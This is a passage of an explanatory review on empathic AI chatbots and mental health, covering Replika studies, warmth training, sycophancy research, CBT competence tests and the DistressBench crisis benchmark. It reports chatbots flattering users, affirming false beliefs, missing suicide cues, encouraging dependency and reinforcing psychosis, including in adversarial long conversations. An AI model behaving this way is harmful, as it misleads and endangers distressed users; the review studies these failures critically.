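The interviews by Yuan and colleagues accompanied a much larger analysis of Reddit posts. The team identified people who wrote about "my Replika" and compared their posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. Software classified each post by whether it resembled posts from forums about loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

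The researchers matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress beforehand. They subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences. The results appear to be in percentage points of a person's posts.

| Extra increase among Replika users | Compared with users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people who did not post about AI |
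|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

All nine differences are statistically significant. Matching reduces the bias that would arise if Replika users were lonelier to begin with, and difference-in-differences removes the effect of personal traits that don't change over time. Neither method can account for a bereavement or breakup that led someone to Replika and also made their posts sadder. This explanation is hard to dismiss because language about grief also rose, at least relative to the two groups that used other technology.

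The date is another weakness, since people may use Replika for months before they post about it. The analysis also covered people's whole Reddit history, apparently including the Replika forums, where loneliness is a natural topic. Some of the increase may therefore reflect people having a new place to write about loneliness they already felt.

Still, one of the interviews shows how harm could occur. A young woman said Replika had taught her to think before making decisions, though it didn't understand her as a real person would. Yet she no longer saw much need for friends, because "Replika is enough for me", and when she tried to get out more, she usually ended up chatting with it in bed.

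### Reports of benefit

By contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found signs in app reviews that companions ease loneliness. Ash's users also became less lonely over ten weeks, and they spent time with someone from outside their home 2.05 times a week, up from 1.43. If Ash were replacing time with other people, one would expect this number to fall.

These results could mislead, because people who write reviews are mostly those who cared enough about an app to keep it, and Ash's users may have gone out more because their depression was lifting anyway. But they don't necessarily contradict the studies of companions, because a chatbot can relieve loneliness and still take time away from friends. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports this pattern for companions that mimic emotional intelligence.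 Ash's makers also designed it to treat a problem, while Character.AI offers characters to spend time with. In the randomised Replika trial, three weeks of brief daily chats made no overall difference to social health, so any harm may depend on heavier or longer use.

### Why these studies cannot isolate empathy

Heavy, long-term use is the hardest thing to study in a randomised trial. Half of the Character.AI users had been on the platform for more than a year when they joined the study, and some chatted for over three hours a day. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign lonely people to use a chatbot that much, and a four-week trial would be too short to show a friendship lapsing over several months.

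But these users chose their chatbot and how much to use it, rather than being assigned a warm or cold one. The chatbots they chose were not only warm but also always available, willing to play any character and unlikely to disagree. The year-long studies measured how much people used chatbots and what for, but not how empathic they found the replies. Asking about this would help only a little, because loneliness or fondness for the chatbot would probably affect people's answers.

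A sudden change to a product comes closer to an experiment, since users don't choose when it happens. Yuan and colleagues mention that Replika's maker once removed erotic role-play from the app, which distressed many users. Their distress is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that the feature had helped them, and role-play is not empathy. A company would produce more informative evidence by making its chatbot's replies plainer for some users a few months before the rest and recording everyone's symptoms throughout.

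## Tests of whether warm chatbots give safe and competent help

A warm reply can still be wrong, flattering or dangerous. Researchers can check for this without recruiting patients, by sending messages to a chatbot and scoring its replies. This lets them study situations, such as a suicidal crisis, in which it would be unethical to leave a real person alone with a chatbot. However, most of these tests score only what the chatbot writes, not how it affects anyone's health.

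### What training for warmth does to accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) is the clearest test of whether making a chatbot warmer changes more than its tone. (Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the three-week sycophancy trial.) The team had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, and told it to keep the meaning and the facts. The rewrites contained more expressions of empathy, validation and informal language. The team then trained five models on them: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

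The original and warm versions of each model answered questions that have a correct answer. The originals got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were.

| Questions | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average, after adjustment | 7.4 |
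| With a sad remark added | 11.9 |
| With a false belief added | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotional remark added | 12.1 |

Out of 100 questions, a warm model got about 7 more wrong than the original, and about 12 more when the user sounded sad. Anger or happiness in the user's message made no significant difference. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst conditions, since none of the four task averages reaches 10.

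In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects the claim, while the warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees with it. The Oxford Internet Institute's public summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a more worrying example. Most models confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

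Extra training can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so the team ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

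The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so training on rewritten conversations does not by itself make models much less accurate. However, the cold replies were also more direct and concise, which may have helped their accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect to warmth training, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. Kirk's team and Anthropic's researchers also found more sycophancy when they steered models towards warmth, so the problem is unlikely to come from one training method.

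It is less clear how much this matters in mental health support, since few people in distress ask about the shape of the Earth and these models are now old. But people with depression often hold false beliefs about themselves, such as that nobody would want to hear from them, and a chatbot that hesitates to contradict a sad user could reinforce those beliefs. Ibrahim's team also found early evidence that warm models side with users too readily when giving personal advice.

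### Telling validation from sycophancy

Therapists validate a feeling by acknowledging that it makes sense in the circumstances. They can do this without agreeing with what the person believes or plans to do. In a single reply, however, validation and sycophancy can look much the same. Suppose the student who failed her exam writes that her friends must think she is stupid, so she is going to stop seeing them. Two invented replies are:

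- "That makes sense. Most people want to hide when they feel ashamed. Has any of them said something that gave you that impression?"
- "That makes sense. You deserve people who respect you, and stepping back is a healthy choice."

The first reply validates her shame and questions the belief behind it, while the second endorses a plan based on a guess. Both sound warm, and an outside reader could easily give them the same empathy score. The second might even be good advice if her friends had mocked her, but the reader can't know whether they did. This may partly explain why perceived empathy and uncritical agreement overlapped on the Social Sycophancy Scale.

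*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people over many cases. It tested 11 models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven open ones from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and reports that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The widely quoted figure of 49% does appear in the paper, but it seems to be in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's action 39% of the time. The models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%, which is more than twice as often. The models also affirmed 51% of posters on a Reddit forum whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 47% of statements about harmful acts such as faking a signature. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which is probably where the 49 comes from. The Decoder also describes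 the gaps on general advice as percentage points, from 38 for Mistral-7B to 55 for Llama-17B.

These percentages exclude replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the user's action. For general advice, that left a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model. The models often didn't take a side, but when they did, they usually sided with the user.

In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up more convinced that they were right (by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 0.49 points). According to a 2025 preprint of the paper, they also rated its replies about 9% higher, and it mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why its users were less willing to make amends.

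Cheng's team also varied tone and agreement separately in an experiment with 804 people who read replies to an imagined conflict. Agreement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, humanlike tone had no significant effect on either. Warm wording alone may therefore do little harm to people's judgment, but training chatbots to use it may also make them agree with users more.

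Practitioners who worked with researchers at Brown University list "deceptive empathy" among the ethical violations of chatbots that act as counsellors. The term refers to expressions of care or understanding that suggest a bond that doesn't exist. A chatbot could do this even if it were accurate and challenged its users when necessary.

### Skill in delivering therapy

Most comparisons of chatbots with therapists use single replies, which provide little evidence of whether a chatbot can run a session. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress a full session of CBT with a chatbot. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the session lasted 30 minutes and the chatbot ran on a locally hosted LLM. A second model tracked the conversation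 and the time, and guided the chatbot from one stage of therapy to the next.

Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers use to rate human therapists. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for the human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

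The gap between the chatbot and human therapists depends on which studies of therapists one uses. The chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations lower than therapists across all 17 studies, but only 0.08 lower in the six best, a difference that could be due to chance. In the five studies of medium quality, it scored 0.52 higher. The therapists' overall lead must therefore come mostly from the other six studies, which presumably had the weakest methods.

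The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as communicating empathy and validating feelings. It was less good at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them towards their own insights and adapting techniques to the individual. Such a chatbot might respond kindly to the student's shame and suggest a standard exercise, but never discover that she thinks one failed exam proves she doesn't belong at university.

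This comparison has several weaknesses. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, the scale was made for audio or video recordings of therapists, and the human therapists had treated different patients with different problems. Herbener also told Dolan that skill in delivering therapy is not the same as clinical effectiveness.

Acevedo and colleagues made a more direct comparison using ChatGPT-3.5, a much older model. They had the chatbot and a psychiatrist each conduct a 45-minute typed session with a role-playing patient, using the same clinical scenario (Psychiatric News, 2025). Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees read the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists*, 29% rated the human as highly effective and fewer than 10% rated ChatGPT that way. Because there was only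 one transcript of each, the result could depend heavily on which psychiatrist took part.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026) used transcripts of role-played sessions with licensed therapists as its standard and found that LLMs were limited in both empathy and consistency.

Products also differ in how they respond. Chin, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, sent messages about low mood to ChatGPT, Replika, Woebot, Wysa, SimSimi, Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. Replika expressed empathy in 28 of 36 replies, while ChatGPT mostly gave information (40 of 42) and Woebot nearly always asked for clarification. Some products ignored requests for help. Replika would have scored far higher than Woebot on empathy, but asking for clarification is often a sensible way to start.

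### Delusions and suicidal hints

In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested how chatbots handle stigma, delusions and hints of suicide. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that LLMs express stigma and encourage delusional thinking. Quartz reports that the chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal prompts only about 80% of the time. In the best-known exchange, a user says they have just lost their job and asks about tall bridges in New York, and the chatbot lists some, missing that the user may be considering suicide. *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) identifies that chatbot as GPT-4o.

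Other tests found similar problems:

- **Psychosis.** A study led by Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, tested ChatGPT on messages that showed signs such as suspiciousness or grandiosity. The Washington Times (2026) reports that ChatGPT was 26 times more likely to give a less appropriate response to them. A ratio like this doesn't tell us how common such responses were.
- **Mental health apps.** Scienceline (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots on suicidal messages. Twenty-four were for mental health care, and the other five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. None of the 29 met the full standard for responding to a crisis, according to Moen.
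- **Indirect signals.** *Between Help and Harm* (2025) drew on more than 2,000 messages to test GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and Llama 4 Scout. In the 2026 journal version, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that all the models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies.

Newer models seem to respond better when the danger is explicit. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on 300 role-played conversations about suicide that 50 clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. All the models did worse on eating disorders, which users may present as dieting or discipline.

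### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

TIME reported on 9 October 2026 that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The report was probably based on DistressBench, which the data company Scale AI released that month and whose results show the same pattern.

Rein and colleagues had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide or self-harm and list the criteria a good reply to each should meet. They tested 25 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3. Three LLM judges checked the replies against these criteria and agreed with clinicians at least as well as clinicians agreed with each other. The table shows the share of criteria that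 models met, weighted by importance, and the best model differs from row to row.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

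Several models met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion and less than 50% of those for de-escalation. Rein and colleagues call this "warmth without intervention". (The low figure for disclaimers matters less, because the software that drafted the criteria put a disclaimer in every list.)

When a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. Missing a step can mean giving a general crisis line when the clinician wanted a more specific service. Of 200 conversations with a missed step that the team examined, 18% offered no route to human help in the final reply, and 5.5% offered none at any point. That is about 6% (0.353 × 0.18) and 2% (0.353 × 0.055) of all fully recognised crises. "Frequently fail to refer" therefore overstates these results, although 2% could still be a lot of people for a widely used chatbot.

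Rein and colleagues cite bleaker results from Bentley and colleagues, who tested ten general-purpose models. Detecting risk was again the strongest skill, but no model scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care.

DistressBench is limited by its invented users and by criteria that assume American crisis services. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a better reply. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, but those they would not send still met 58.2%.

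The test also found that Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter. The team could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. This happened to 34.2% of replies to users who were becoming more agitated and 0.8% of replies to users planning suicide. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have counted these empty replies as safe too.

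Most of the conversations had only one or three messages from the user. In a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, testers tried to provoke Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite into bad behaviour and succeeded in 18. The most common failure was sycophancy during a crisis (15 conversations), followed by encouraging dependency and reinforcing psychosis (10 each). Ordinary users don't try to do this, so these numbers don't estimate everyday risk, but someone who returns to a chatbot every night may build a similar rapport without meaning to.

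### Whether developers can train for warmth and competence together

Defenders of empathic chatbots can argue that warmth and competence don't have to conflict, since good therapists manage both. Ibrahim's team does not claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. They suggest rewarding both warmth and accuracy during training, or using examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether this would work.

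A model that does well on restraint or kindness can also do well on action. In the 2026 DistressBench tests, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 met 88.4% of all the criteria and had the highest score in five of the seven categories. However, its typical reply was 747 words, more than twice the typical length for the 25 models, and someone in crisis may not read that much. After adjustment for length, it fell from first to seventh. Rein and colleagues think this adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan adds length.

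Developers may also be able to add therapeutic skill to an existing model. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial of an add-on made by the company Limbic. Participants had a typed CBT session with an LLM, with the same LLM plus the add-on, or with one of six human therapists. Clinicians who did not know who or what had delivered each session scored those with the add-on 43% higher than those with the LLM alone. Because the LLM was the same, the improvement must come from the add-on. Higher ratings from clinicians might not mean that patients recover faster, though.

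Neither result directly tests the trade-off between warmth and accuracy that Ibrahim's team found. To do that, researchers would train copies of one model for warmth alone, for accuracy alone and for both, then compare how often each copy corrects sad users who are wrong.

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory that, according to Quartz, found no good evidence that chatbots or wellness apps can replace trained mental health professionals. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, warned that leaving the field unregulated invites harms such as wrong diagnoses and the misuse of private information. The advisory came out before the Kai trial and DistressBench, but neither contradicts it. Kai did better than a group therapy that had not reduced anxiety, and DistressBench covers only a few minutes of a professional's work. The small average benefits in clinical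 trials are also consistent with the advisory, because a chatbot could relieve some symptoms without being able to diagnose an illness or take responsibility for a patient in danger.
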